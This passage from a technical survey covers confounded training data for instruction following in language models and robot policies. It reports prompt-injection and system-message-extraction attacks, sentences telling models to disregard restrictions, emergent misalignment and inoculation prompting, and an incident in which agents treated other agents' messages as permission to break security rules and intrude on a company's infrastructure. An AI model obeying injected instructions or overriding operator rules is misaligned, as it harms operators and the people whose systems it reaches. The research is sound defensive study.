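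Farajidizaji and Raina had the models answer without writing out any reasoning first, which probably made the habit harder to override. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of 1,012 requests that go against common fine-tuning conventions, compares versions of the same models that do and don't reason before answering. The larger Qwen3 model scored 54.2 percent with reasoning and 40.3 percent without, and a smaller one scored 49.2 and 30.4 percent. The best model in that comparison, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7 percent. All of these models are more than a year old.

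Liu and colleagues tested a newer and much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by replacing the task description with "xxxx" and telling the model that it could ask a question instead of acting. It still acted in 94.6 percent of its responses in the shopping environment and 81.3 percent in the household one. In household situations where the previous steps suggested an obvious next step, it acted 99.7 percent of the time, compared with 28.9 percent where there was still a choice to make. These results show how readily the model continues from context when it has no usable instruction. Whether it would override a clear instruction was not tested, since the experiment that substituted other tasks used only smaller open models.

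### Pairs that differ only in the instruction

Contrastive pairs are the counterpart to the balanced pictures in visual question answering. Each pair is two prompts with the same text but different instructions, chosen so that the right answer changes. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) uses such pairs to study how models process instructions. In one set, the model must give either the first or the last letter of a word. These pairs would also make good training data, for the same reason as the balanced pictures.

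Liu and colleagues trained on a cheaper version that needs no new answers. They take a recorded response and measure its average loss twice, once with the original task in the prompt and once with a similar task in its place. Let r be the second loss divided by the first, and r₀ the same ratio before fine-tuning. They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log r₀ − log r)

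If a model stops using the task description, it will assign the old response the same probability under both tasks, so r will fall towards 1. The penalty applies whenever r drops below its starting value, so it is meant to preserve the model's original dependence on the description.

On types of task absent from training, this raised the average success rate from 42.5 to 47.6 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 47.1 to 52.6 percent for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-8B also repeated the old action less often after the task changed. Choosing the substitute task at random gave almost no benefit, perhaps because the recorded response was already so unlikely under an unrelated task that the model could learn little from the contrast.

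The method has two weaknesses compared with counterfactual labels. It teaches the model that the old response fits the new task less well, but not what to do instead. That lesson is also wrong when two similar tasks share their next step, such as opening the same cupboard, because the old response is then right for both.

Contrastive pairs can also consist of two wordings of one request with the same right answer. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, describes a method that trains on such pairs, called Contrastive Instruction Tuning. Choi's own experiment used one fixed instruction to fine-tune models to judge whether a passage answers a search query. For the two smaller models, this reduced the variation in performance across paraphrases of the instruction by 54 to 71 percent. These models may have learned that the paraphrases mean the same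 thing, but a model that ignored the instruction would show no variation. Testing on paraphrases can't distinguish these possibilities. Asking the same models to translate the passage would show whether they still follow instructions.

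## Teaching language models which instructions come from the operator

Some text a language model receives looks like an instruction but comes from someone who is not entitled to give one. Suppose a company uses a model to translate customers' emails into French, and one email ends "Please write back today and confirm my refund." The model should translate that sentence, although it should carry out the same request if it came from the company.

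Chat models receive text as messages with roles. The operator usually writes the system message, which comes first and sets the task or the rules. The user message contains what the person using the product types, and tool messages contain the results of web searches and other programs. Software joins the messages into one sequence of tokens, with special markers that show where each message starts and which role it has.

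The training data must therefore also teach the model to act on the operator's words because the operator said them, whatever their topic or position in the prompt. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent case in which models failed to do this. OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of them had treated messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

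The earlier measure of necessity also applies here. Let C be the texts of two messages without their labels, and let the role R indicate which message came from the operator. The data make the role necessary only if I(A;R|C), the information R adds to C about the right response A, is above zero.

### Swapping the two messages

Developers often train models to resist users who try to override the system message. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models learn to identify who is speaking or only to recognize what an attack looks like. The usual tests can't distinguish the two, because the attack is always in the user message.

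They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on security data of this kind and gave it system messages that told it to refuse certain requests. They then added a sentence telling it to disregard those restrictions, either in the user message or at the end of the system message. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 percent of requests when the sentence came from the user and 99.2 percent when it came from the operator. Before fine-tuning, the figures were 100 and 74 percent. It's hard to tell what an operator wants after setting a restriction and then canceling it, so refusing in that case isn't clearly wrong. But after the security training, it made almost no difference whether the sentence came from the user or the operator.

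For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues wrote about 2,300 training examples that contained no attacks. The system messages contained 50 different tasks, and each user message could be read either as material for the task or as a request of its own. In one example, the task was to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The right response was "Hypothetical", not an answer to the question.

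They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on these examples and tested it as a password checker. The test messages came from online games in which people try to make a model reveal its system message or grant them access. The model did much better than before, but it still followed some user requests that resembled its training tasks, such as checking grammar. Such requests had always appeared in the system message during training, so the data did not separate a text's content from its role.

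To check for this shortcut, Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages in examples kept out of training. A model that used the roles should have changed its answers, but the outputs stayed largely the same. They then added swapped examples to the training data, in which the right response again followed the system message and ignored the user's. If every example has a swapped copy with a different right answer, I(A;R|C), the information the roles give about the right answer once the content is known, rises from 0 to 1 bit.

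| Attacks | Resisted before training | After the original examples | With swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust, revealing the system message | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, granting access | 4% | 33% | 72% |

A developer who saw only the first two rows could have concluded that the original data were good enough. Wang and colleagues report no control with the same number of extra unswapped examples, so some of the later gain may come from having more data. Extra data alone seems unlikely to explain a rise from 33 to 96 percent, given that the swap test had already revealed the fault.

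### Closeness to the start of the prompt

Swapping left one confound, because the system message always came first and its task was always at the very beginning. Real operators often write something else before the task, such as "You are an AI assistant" or some background.

When Wang and colleagues put general sentences like that before the task, the model trained on swapped examples became much worse at resisting attacks. The same sentences did much less harm when placed after the task. In a simplified test, where the model had to say whether the user's message contained a password, one insertion cut its success rate from 100 percent to below 50 percent.

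The meaning of the inserted sentences might have distracted the model, so Wang and colleagues also tried blank tokens. In a third version, they changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence. All three changes weakened the effect of the operator's instruction. The model had apparently learned to give special weight to whatever was nearest the start of the prompt, and to give equal weight to the operator's actual task and the user's request.

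Adding training examples that put general sentences before the task also reduced this problem. Wang and colleagues still object to repairing data this way, because each repair fixes one shortcut and training will probably produce another. They suspect that the role markers are too weak a signal, partly because little pretraining text contains them.

Their alternative is to mark the roles more strongly in the input. Normally, the position number of the first token in the user message is one higher than that of the last token in the system message. They added 256 or 512 to the position number of every user token, which kept the normal order within each message but put the user tokens numerically far from the system tokens. Just training the network's representation of the role markers helped much less.

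With the original 2,300 examples, the gap raised Llama's resistance on the two Tensor Trust tests from 33 to 62 percent and from 33 to 37 percent. Swapped examples without a gap reached 96 and 72 percent, so changing the data helped this model more than adding the gap. For closeness to the start, however, the gap was more effective than changing the data, as models trained on swapped examples resisted attacks better with the gap than with extra padded examples. Accuracy on ordinary password checks was 96 or 97 percent with the gap and 98 without it.

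In Hermann and colleagues' terms, the gap makes the role more available to the network, while crossing makes the competing cues less predictive. A developer can use both methods.

The objection that repairs never end is strongest against a developer who waits for each shortcut to appear before fixing it. She could instead write pairs of texts first, then choose at random which text goes in the system message and which in the user's message. She could also vary the length of both messages and put the main task at the beginning, middle or end of the system message. She can't vary the order of the messages, because in the usual format the system message always comes first. The model could therefore still use order to tell the roles apart, but this is harmless as long as the format holds.

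### Ranking instructions that conflict

The password checker never has to obey its users, but most assistants do. Developers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy, a ranking of roles that applies when instructions conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's version. The model provider's system message ranks first, followed by the application developer's message, the user's and finally the output of tools. (Under this scheme, the company that deploys the model writes the developer message.)

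They define the right behaviour step by step, starting with all possible responses. Going from the highest role to the lowest, they keep only the responses that satisfy each role's instructions, skipping any role that would leave none. If the operator asks for a reply under 50 words and the user asks for French, the model should write a short reply in French. If the user asks for 500 words, the 50-word limit still applies. Read literally, the rule would ignore a whole message if one demand in it conflicted with a higher role's instructions. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) instead asks the model to reject only the conflicting parts. Only half of its training requests conflict with the system message, so a model can't succeed by always ignoring the user.

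Guo and colleagues designed their dataset to avoid teaching the model to refuse whenever a password or something similar comes up, which would be another shortcut. Some of their examples look forbidden but aren't, such as a request about a password that the higher-ranking message says is not confidential. They trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning while a second model kept writing new conflicting messages. Average robustness on 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. The score for conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, but the score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The model's user preference score fell slightly, from 0.46 to 0.40.

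To make grading easier, Guo and colleagues put hostile instructions only in the lower-ranking messages. This recreates the confound that Wang and colleagues identified, because a model could do well by recognising hostile text. The examples that only look forbidden make that strategy less effective, but moving the same sentence between roles would be a more direct test.

Chen and colleagues varied the content of instructions almost independently of their role. They wrote simple text-processing instructions, each with a short program that computes the right output, and put every ordered pair of them in the system and user messages. In one example, the system message asks the model to enclose the user's message in tags, while the user's message asks it to swap uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The correct response is the user's sentence, unaltered, inside tags. Another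 example reverses the two kinds of task, so the correct response swaps the case instead of adding tags. After removing pairs with empty or identical outputs, they had 9,544 examples.

The researchers trained two models to prefer the right response over the one that obeyed the user. To measure the effect, they divided each model's performance with conflicting instructions by its performance without them. On four benchmarks with quite different conflicts, this ratio rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma4-12B. In one test, the original Qwen model tried to run an installation command because a file it was reading contained an instruction to do so. After training, it summarised the file and asked first.

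This is good evidence that crossed examples can teach a model something general about roles, even when the examples look nothing like normal use. But user messages in this dataset are only material to process, so a model trained on nothing else might stop following users' requests. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points. In a few cases, however, the models did better with a conflicting message than without one, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the training data should include examples without conflicts.

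### One request under several policies

Two operators may want different responses to the same request. A publisher serving readers in Islamic countries might want no alcohol in its stories, while a games company might allow fight scenes but no severed limbs. If all the training examples follow the same rules, the right response depends only on the request.

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, paired each request with four policies, chosen so that some allowed it and others did not. They scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, made the score negative if the response broke the policy, and took the average. A refusal counted as 0. Before training, with the policy and five worked examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.141 on types of policy absent from the training data. After training on these pairs, it scored 0.293, but the share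 of its responses that were helpful and broke the policy also rose, from 3 to 8 percent.

Training a model on an instruction hierarchy does not seem to be a substitute. Zhang and colleagues believed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o-mini to rank instructions, but adding the policy to the model's prompt lowered its score from 0.281 to 0.251. A model can rank the operator above the user and still apply its own default rules when the operator has relaxed them.

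These models are now old, but newer moderation models allow a clearer test. A moderation model decides whether content breaks the rules, and recent ones read those rules from the prompt. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) took content that broke a supplied rule and deleted only that rule, which made the content acceptable. Qwen3-4B, a general model, then labeled the content safe 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers had trained to apply supplied policies, labeled it safe only 36 percent of the time.

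The general model's figure may overstate how well it did. With the full policy, its F1 score, which falls with both missed violations and false alarms, was only 26.9 percent, so it may have judged some of this content safe even with every rule present. That can't explain DynaGuard's poor result. DynaGuard's accuracy also fell from 81.7 to 74.2 percent when the same rules appeared in a different order.

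Li and colleagues responded by never using the same list of rules twice in training. This prevents a model from memorising the list, but it varies the lists without crossing them with the content. Whenever the content was unsafe, the list included the rule it broke, so content that was harmful by ordinary standards would still be labelled unsafe. The model did have to read the list to give the number of the rule that applied.

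Relabelling the same content under different rules removes the remaining shortcut. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, narrows a rule, adds an exemption or extends the rule to something previously allowed, and then relabels the content. It also varies the order, titles and wording of the rules. Its accuracy under changed rules was 74.2 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B. *Shieldstral* (2026) pairs each text with two questions about closely related categories, one with the answer "yes" and the other "no".

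The same design works for ordinary assistants. Each training example in *SyRuP* (2026) contains a system message, a request and two responses. The rejected response is a good answer to the same request under a different system message, so a model can't tell from the request alone which response to prefer.

These results suggest that models follow a supplied rule part of the time and a memorised default the rest of the time. Even the model trained on relabelled content was wrong about a quarter of the time when the rules changed. An operator should therefore test a new policy on requests where it differs from common practice, since a model would get most other requests right without being given the policy.

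### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use an instruction during training to keep a behaviour out of the finished model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Normally the model would learn both habits. When they added the system message "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it afterwards, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When they used a message about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

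They used the same method against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Training with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system message greatly reduced the bad behaviour once they removed the message. The message's meaning mattered, because one with similar wording that didn't mention the flaw in the code had no such effect.

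Tan and colleagues suggest that a model told to speak Spanish already gives Spanish answers a high probability, so training does little to make it speak Spanish in general. In the same way, the colour of the walls can keep a robot from learning the words of a request. Wichers and colleagues found, in a companion paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), that messages that brought out the behaviour more strongly before training were better at suppressing it afterwards.

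A message that appears in every example adds 0 bits of information, like "moving slowly" in the engineer's requests, so when the message is absent the model has to rely on what it knew before. In another experiment, Tan and colleagues used equal numbers of Spanish and French answers and added the message only to the Spanish ones. The message then added 1 bit of information about which language to use, and the model reliably answered in French when the message was absent.

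Some of the suppression does not depend on the message's meaning. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models with fixed but irrelevant messages, such as a fact about Venus. In several of their seven set-ups, the models then showed less of what they had learned when the message was removed, including the habits they were meant to keep. Using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation message usually brought back the wanted habits, but often the unwanted ones too. The message's meaning still has some effect. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that messages describing the bad behaviour cut emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.3 percent or less, beyond the effect of placebo messages.

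Inoculation can work without an instruction. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the instruction with a removable set of extra weights that already produced the unwanted behaviour. Training the model with these weights attached and then removing them also suppressed the behaviour. So successful inoculation does not show that a model has learned to do something only when told to.

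Later tests show that inoculated models often learn a different condition from the one intended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the system message "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system message, these models almost never gave their name as Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. With the original message, the inoculated models did so almost every time, and they did so at substantial rates even when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Results varied widely between training runs, and with a different inoculation message the behaviour returned only for very similar prompts.

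*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found much the same with an invented word as the cue. Denying that the word applied often still brought out the behaviour. But shared wording explains only part of the effect. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the best predictor of whether a prompt would revive a behaviour was how closely the model's internal state resembled its state during training, ahead of similarity in wording or meaning.

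The missing contrast can be added to the data. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied six cases in which most training examples showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together, and 5 percent showed only the wanted one. They kept the inoculation message on the examples with both traits. They gave the examples with only the wanted trait a variety of other messages, including direct negations of the inoculation message, and repeated those examples until they made up a quarter of the training. If the examples are sorted perfectly by whether they show the unwanted trait, the message now adds about 0.81 bits of information about whether that trait should appear.

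The unwanted trait then appeared less often under unrelated prompts in all six cases, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. A control used the same examples, repeated equally often, but with the inoculation message on all of them. It did better than ordinary inoculation and worse than the new method, so part of the improvement came from matching messages to examples. Wrongly treating mixed examples as clean made the unwanted trait much more common, while leaving the inoculation message on clean examples did little harm, so leaving the message on is safer when a developer is unsure about an example.

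## Whether a training objective can replace crossed data

An engineer who doesn't want to replace thousands of confounded recordings could instead change the training loss, the structure of the network, or the way the robot turns the network's predictions into movements. Lian and colleagues describe collecting scenes that suit several tasks as the "long-term and fundamental solution". But they point out that replacing existing data on a large scale is expensive, and they propose a new loss to make better use of the data that already exist.

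### What the recordings leave open

There is a simple argument that no such method can work from the recordings alone. The first kitchen dataset would look the same whether the engineer wanted the request or the kitchen to decide what the robot does. A training method that starts from the same network and the same recordings produces the same policy in both cases, so that policy must be wrong in at least one of them. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine which policy is right.

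The argument doesn't rule out a training method that makes the request decide. Even a slight bias toward using the request would break the tie in the request's favour, but that bias comes from the method's designer. It also helps only if the policy can work out how to wash a cup, either from the recordings in the white kitchen or from pretraining. Otherwise, the bias pushes the policy away from opening the drawer without showing it what to do instead.

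### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, trains one network to predict each movement twice, once from the scene alone and once from the scene and the instruction. Each token in the network's input can use information only from the tokens before it. LangForce adds 64 trainable tokens, and the part of the network that produces movements receives only their output. In the scene-only branch, these tokens come after the image but before the instruction, so they contain no information about the instruction. In the full branch, they come after both.

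The loss is

loss = 0.7 × (error of the full branch) + 0.3 × (error of the scene-only branch) − 0.1 × R

The last term rewards actions that carry information about the instruction. In theory,

R = log π(a | s, l) − log p(a | s)

where π is the full policy and p the scene-only policy. By Bayes' rule, R also measures how much easier it is to guess the instruction after seeing the action as well as the scene. An action that the scene already predicts perfectly earns nothing.

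If the scene-only branch is well fitted, the average reward R over the recordings can't exceed I(A;L|S), which is zero in the first kitchen dataset. So the reward can strengthen the use of instructions only where the data already make them somewhat informative.

The term that Lian and colleagues compute differs from the one in the theory. They measure how well the network predicts the words of the instruction from the image and the 64 tokens of the scene-only branch. Those tokens depend only on the image, so the calculation doesn't use the demonstrated action. This makes it unclear why the term helps, but it did when they trained on BridgeData V2 and Fractal and tested on the four tasks of SimplerEnv.

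| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 55.2% |
| Standard model, also trained to guess the instruction from the image | 56.9% |
| With the 64 tokens only | 57.5% |
| With both branches but without R | 61.3% |
| With R, but without training the scene-only branch to predict movements | 63.3% |
| Full method | 66.5% |

The tokens account for about 2 points of the 11.3-point gain, the second branch for about 4 and R for about 5. The second row suggests that training a robot to produce instructions helps it little unless the words are tied to its actions. Tripling R's weight lowered success to 61.6 percent.

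The results are compatible with the ceiling. The instruction had already lowered the loss on the same training data, so the training objective had an existing effect to strengthen. SimplerEnv is also a limited test of instruction following, because each of its tasks has its own scene.

Lian and colleagues' tests on a real robot made the model rely more on the instruction, but so did the training data, which included 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce picked and placed the right vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the standard model. The new loss improved results here, but it was used with crossed data rather than in place of it.

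### Exaggerating the effect of the instruction

Counterfactual action guidance, a method from Fang and colleagues, leaves the trained policy as it is. At each step, the robot computes one movement with the instruction and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_scene + w(a_full − a_scene)

With w = 1, this is the ordinary policy. Suppose the drawer is 10 centimetres to the left of the gripper, the cup is 10 centimetres to the right, and someone asks for the cup. The scene-only prediction is −10, the drawer's position. The full policy responds weakly to the request and predicts −4, a difference of 6. With w = 1.5 the result is −10 + 1.5 × 6 = −1, and with w = 3 it is +8, which is close to the cup. If the full policy had not responded to the request and had also predicted −10, the difference would be zero and no value of w would change the movement.

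Fang and colleagues found that large values of w make movements inaccurate. They chose 1.5 for π0 and π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the scene. The table shows how guidance with a separately trained scene-only policy changed the results on LIBERO-CF, where each request conflicts with the scene's usual task.

| Policy | Touches the named object | Completes the request | Completes the usual task |
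|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% → 11.3% | 0.4% → 2.1% | 78.6% → 41.0% |
| π0 | 28.8% → 37.3% | 9.6% → 10.4% | 45.0% → 25.8% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% → 46.3% | 13.2% → 21.7% | 60.9% → 36.2% |

In every row, the robot stopped doing the usual task much more often than it began doing the requested one. The contrast is greatest for OpenVLA-OFT, which had responded least to its instructions. Guidance can evidently make a robot abandon a habit without enabling it to do the requested task, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a skill the robot lacks.

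The method also works without extra training if the same policy, with its instruction removed, serves as the scene-only branch. This raised π0.5's success rate to 16.8 percent. Developers usually train image generators for this kind of guidance by dropping the text at random. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 that way, its success rate on one group of tasks fell from 24.4 to 3.7 percent, even with guidance. Training without instructions seems to have taught the policy to neglect them.

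### Learning from the scene first

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides training into two stages. The policy, BayesVLA, first learns from half of the recordings, without instructions, which movements make sense in a scene. The researchers then freeze this part and use the other half to train new layers that also receive the instruction. Because the frozen part has already learned most of what can be predicted from the scene, further progress should depend on the instruction. But if every instruction can be inferred from the scene, the second stage has almost no error left to reduce.

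LIBERO-Object is nearly such a case. When Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the instruction from one frame, the remaining uncertainty, H(L|S), was about two billionths. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, BayesVLA succeeded in 10 percent of trials, against 0 or 1 percent for the other policies. They attribute the low score to the limited variety of instructions in the training data. Pretraining may explain part of even that 10 percent, because BayesVLA includes a ready-made grasping model and CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. On the researchers' own dataset, where each instruction names a random one of the four objects on the table, BayesVLA succeeded 84 percent of the time and π0.5 48 percent.

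The same group's later method also starts training without instructions, but it continues to train the whole movement network in the second stage. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with LangForce and π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, a modified version of LIBERO. One set of tests changes the requested object, and another keeps the request but swaps the objects' positions. The figures below are averages over the four suites.

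| Policy | Different object requested | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1% | 21% |
| LangForce | 21% | 7% |
| APT, best version | 28% | 27% |

LangForce was much better than π0.5 at following changed requests but worse at finding objects that had moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that its training loss makes the policy rely too much on words and too little on visual input. The comparison can't confirm this, because the policies also differ in their networks and pretraining. In a separate test, APT did much worse on unfamiliar objects and surroundings without its large-scale robot pretraining, so its advantage does not come from the order of training alone.

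### Keeping the instruction and the scene apart

A more radical change to the network is to prevent any part of it from processing the instruction and the scene together. In *DISC* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one network takes only the instruction as input and generates all the weights of a second, much smaller network. The second network controls the robot and receives only the camera images and the robot's own position. Ren and colleagues describe this design as a structural guarantee against shortcuts.

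It does not guarantee that the instruction matters, because the first network could generate the same weights for every instruction. On the first kitchen dataset, a single set of weights that responded to the colour of the walls would fit every recording.

The evidence for DISC comes from data in which tasks share some or all of the scenes. On LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks, DISC succeeded 94.3 percent of the time and π0.5 succeeded 95.7 percent of the time. But DISC did far better on "turn on the stove and put the frying pan on it" in two kitchens, where it succeeded 92 and 96 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 60 percent for π0.5. π0.5 tended to skip the stove and just move the pan, which is another task in the same scene. For a real robot, Ren and colleagues crossed three objects with three containers and recorded 100 demonstrations of each combination. DISC succeeded in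 86.4 percent of trials, compared with 78.5 percent for the best conventional policy. Because the training data were fully crossed, this result shows that the architecture can help when used with crossed data, but not that it can replace crossed data.

In *Same Scene, Different Task*, Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) use partly crossed data in a method called CRAFT. They start with recordings of tasks such as putting a yellow cube on a yellow plate and a green cube on a green plate. During training, they keep an image but change its request to a new combination, such as putting the yellow cube on the green plate. Nobody has demonstrated the right movement for that image and request, so they borrow a movement from another recording.

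CRAFT represents the skill the robot currently needs, such as placing something on the green plate, separately from the state of the scene. It combines the skill representation from the altered pair with the scene in a real recording of that skill, then trains the policy to predict the movement in the recording. Yang and colleagues report that three vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeeded more often on new combinations with CRAFT. The method needs a demonstration of every skill in at least one combination, and it assumes that later steps don't affect how the robot should carry out the current one.

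### A test with no leftover variation

The strongest challenge to the identifiability argument is a method that works even when its training data are completely confounded. Gerigk and colleagues report one. They trained a robot in a simulator on 200 recordings of moving a cube to the left, all with a brown background, and 200 of moving it to the right, all with a white background. They then reversed the pairings.

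Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the image features. Training improves the classifier while also adjusting the image-processing part of the network to make the classifier fail. The image features keep shifting, so the instruction becomes the more dependable cue for choosing a movement.

With scrubbing, π0's success on the reversed pairings rose from 0 to 62 percent, and the share of trials in which it took the shortcut fell from 100 percent to 0. For π0.5, success rose from 0 to 39 percent, but it still took the shortcut in 39 percent of trials, and its success on the original pairings fell from 97 to 57 percent. On a real robot, the original version of SmolVLA had followed the cup's colour and the background in every reversed trial. With scrubbing, it completed the requested task every time. A simpler method, which penalised attention to the image,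 failed for π0 in a related test, where the model still took the shortcut in 68 percent of trials.

A training objective can therefore replace crossed demonstrations in some cases. It supplies the missing information as an assumption that the image should not determine the task. If an engineer wanted the background to determine the task, the same method would produce the wrong policy. The training data also contained both movements, so the policy only had to learn when to use each one.

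Gerigk and colleagues still needed crossed scenes to tune the method. They chose the strength of the scrubbing separately for each model and type of task by trying values on the reversed pairings, and they know of no reliable way to choose it from the original pairings alone. Tuning this way takes less work than crossing the training data, since nobody has to demonstrate the reversed tasks, but someone still has to set up the scenes and run the robot in them.

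### Demonstrations and guidance compared

Fang and colleagues directly compared guidance with extra demonstrations on a real robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task. The table shows their combined results for four alternative tasks, with ten trials each.

| Demonstrations per alternative task | Without guidance | With guidance |
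|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/40 | 8/40 |
| 1 | 8/40 | 20/40 |
| 2 | 22/40 | 30/40 |

Without any demonstrations of the alternatives, guidance raised the policy's success at putting a cup on a plate from 3 to 8 trials out of 10. The 3 successes without guidance presumably came from its pretraining. The policy never succeeded at the other three tasks, with or without guidance. One demonstration with guidance worked about as well as two without it, and two with guidance worked best.

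Guidance and crossed data are therefore substitutes when the robot can already do the requested task but tends to do the scene's usual task instead. When the robot lacks the skill, guidance can't help until someone provides a demonstration, after which the two are complements. An engineer can get some idea of which case applies by removing the object the robot usually goes for and repeating the request. If the robot now does the task, a different objective may be enough. If it still fails, a demonstration or two is the better first step.

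## What crossed training data do not guarantee

An engineer who records every request in every kitchen hopes that her robot will also obey people in places she never recorded. Her reasoning rests on four premises and reaches a conclusion in two steps:

- In the training data, the goal is independent of everything else in the input.
- Different goals need different actions.
- Training reaches a low loss.
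- Therefore, the policy depends on the instruction in situations like those in the data.
- The policy will depend on the instruction in the same way everywhere else.
- Therefore, instructions will determine what the deployed robot does.

The first conclusion follows from the premises. If two goals are equally common in every scene, a policy that ignores the instruction can do no better than chance, so its average loss is at least 1 bit per choice. A policy that ignores the instruction in only a fraction f of scenes has an average loss of at least f bits. A loss of 0.02 bits on fresh recordings therefore means that the policy ignores the instruction in at most 2 percent of scenes. But each premise can fail, and the claim about "everywhere else" is the weakest.

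### Features that never changed

Crossing makes the goal independent of the features the engineer varied, at least until the arm starts to move and its position reveals the goal. But a feature that never varied is also independent of the goal. If she made every recording by day, her data will pass any test for independence but contain no evidence about how the robot will behave at night.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic. She usually met friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" fit its training equally well. Once the pandemic begins and she prefers video calls, the two rules lead to different actions. They point out that any training period has many such constants, including the absence of a major war.

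*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports on simulated robots that learned to pack a burger and then fries. Every training episode began with two burgers on the table, so a single burger always meant that the robot had already packed the other one. When a test episode began with one burger and the same instruction, the robots skipped the burger and went for the fries.

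### Requests that begin the same way

Two different goals can require the same action at the moment the robot has to choose. In the same fast-food task, every order in the training data was either a burger then fries or a burger then a drink. Both begin with the burger, so a policy could start correctly without reading the order. The researchers then asked for fries followed by a drink.

| Policy | Burger, then fries | Burger, then drink | Fries, then drink (new) |
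|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 60% | 45% | 5% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 75% | 40% | 15% |
| Being-H0.5 | 65% | 40% | 0% |

The policies tended to reach for the burger, as they had at the start of every training episode. An engineer who only counts distinct goals would miss this gap, so she also has to check that the goals call for different actions at each point where she might want the robot to do something else.

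### When training falls short

Even fully crossed data can't help if the network doesn't learn from them. Hou and Zhao's policy failed almost every trial on 16 crossed tasks that it had trained on. *RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder case, in which the robot has to answer a multiple-choice question to work out what to do. Each instruction contains the question and says which lettered block stands for which answer. The robot has to pick up the block for the right answer and put it in a marked zone. The simulator shuffles the blocks and their matching answers every time, so neither a position nor a letter should reveal the right block.

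Yu and colleagues fine-tuned nine VLAs on demonstrations and tested them on new questions in arithmetic, word problems and general knowledge. Half of the tests had four choices and half had ten. The table shows averages for four of the models.

| Policy | Grasps any answer block | Succeeds with the right block |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.7% | 21.8% |
| π0 | 98.4% | 12.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.1% | 12.6% |
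| OpenVLA-OFT | 93.3% | 11.1% |

A robot that always grasped a block at random would be right 17.5 percent of the time. To separate choosing from grasping, Yu and colleagues compute

score = (T/G − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

where T is the rate of success with the right block, G is the rate of grasping any block and N is the number of choices. A score of 0 means random choice and 1 means perfect choice. π0.5 averaged 0.05, and most of the other models were slightly below zero. (Scores far below chance are hard to explain if the right block really was random.)

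Two different failures could produce these results. The policies may never have learned to choose the right block for the training questions, which would mean the training loss was still too high. Guessing among four blocks adds only 2 bits to the loss over a whole recording, and guessing among ten adds 3.3 bits, so a policy that moves well but guesses the block can have a loss close to that of a fully trained policy. Or the policies may have memorised the training questions without learning to solve new ones. The success rate on new questions is not enough to distinguish these failures.

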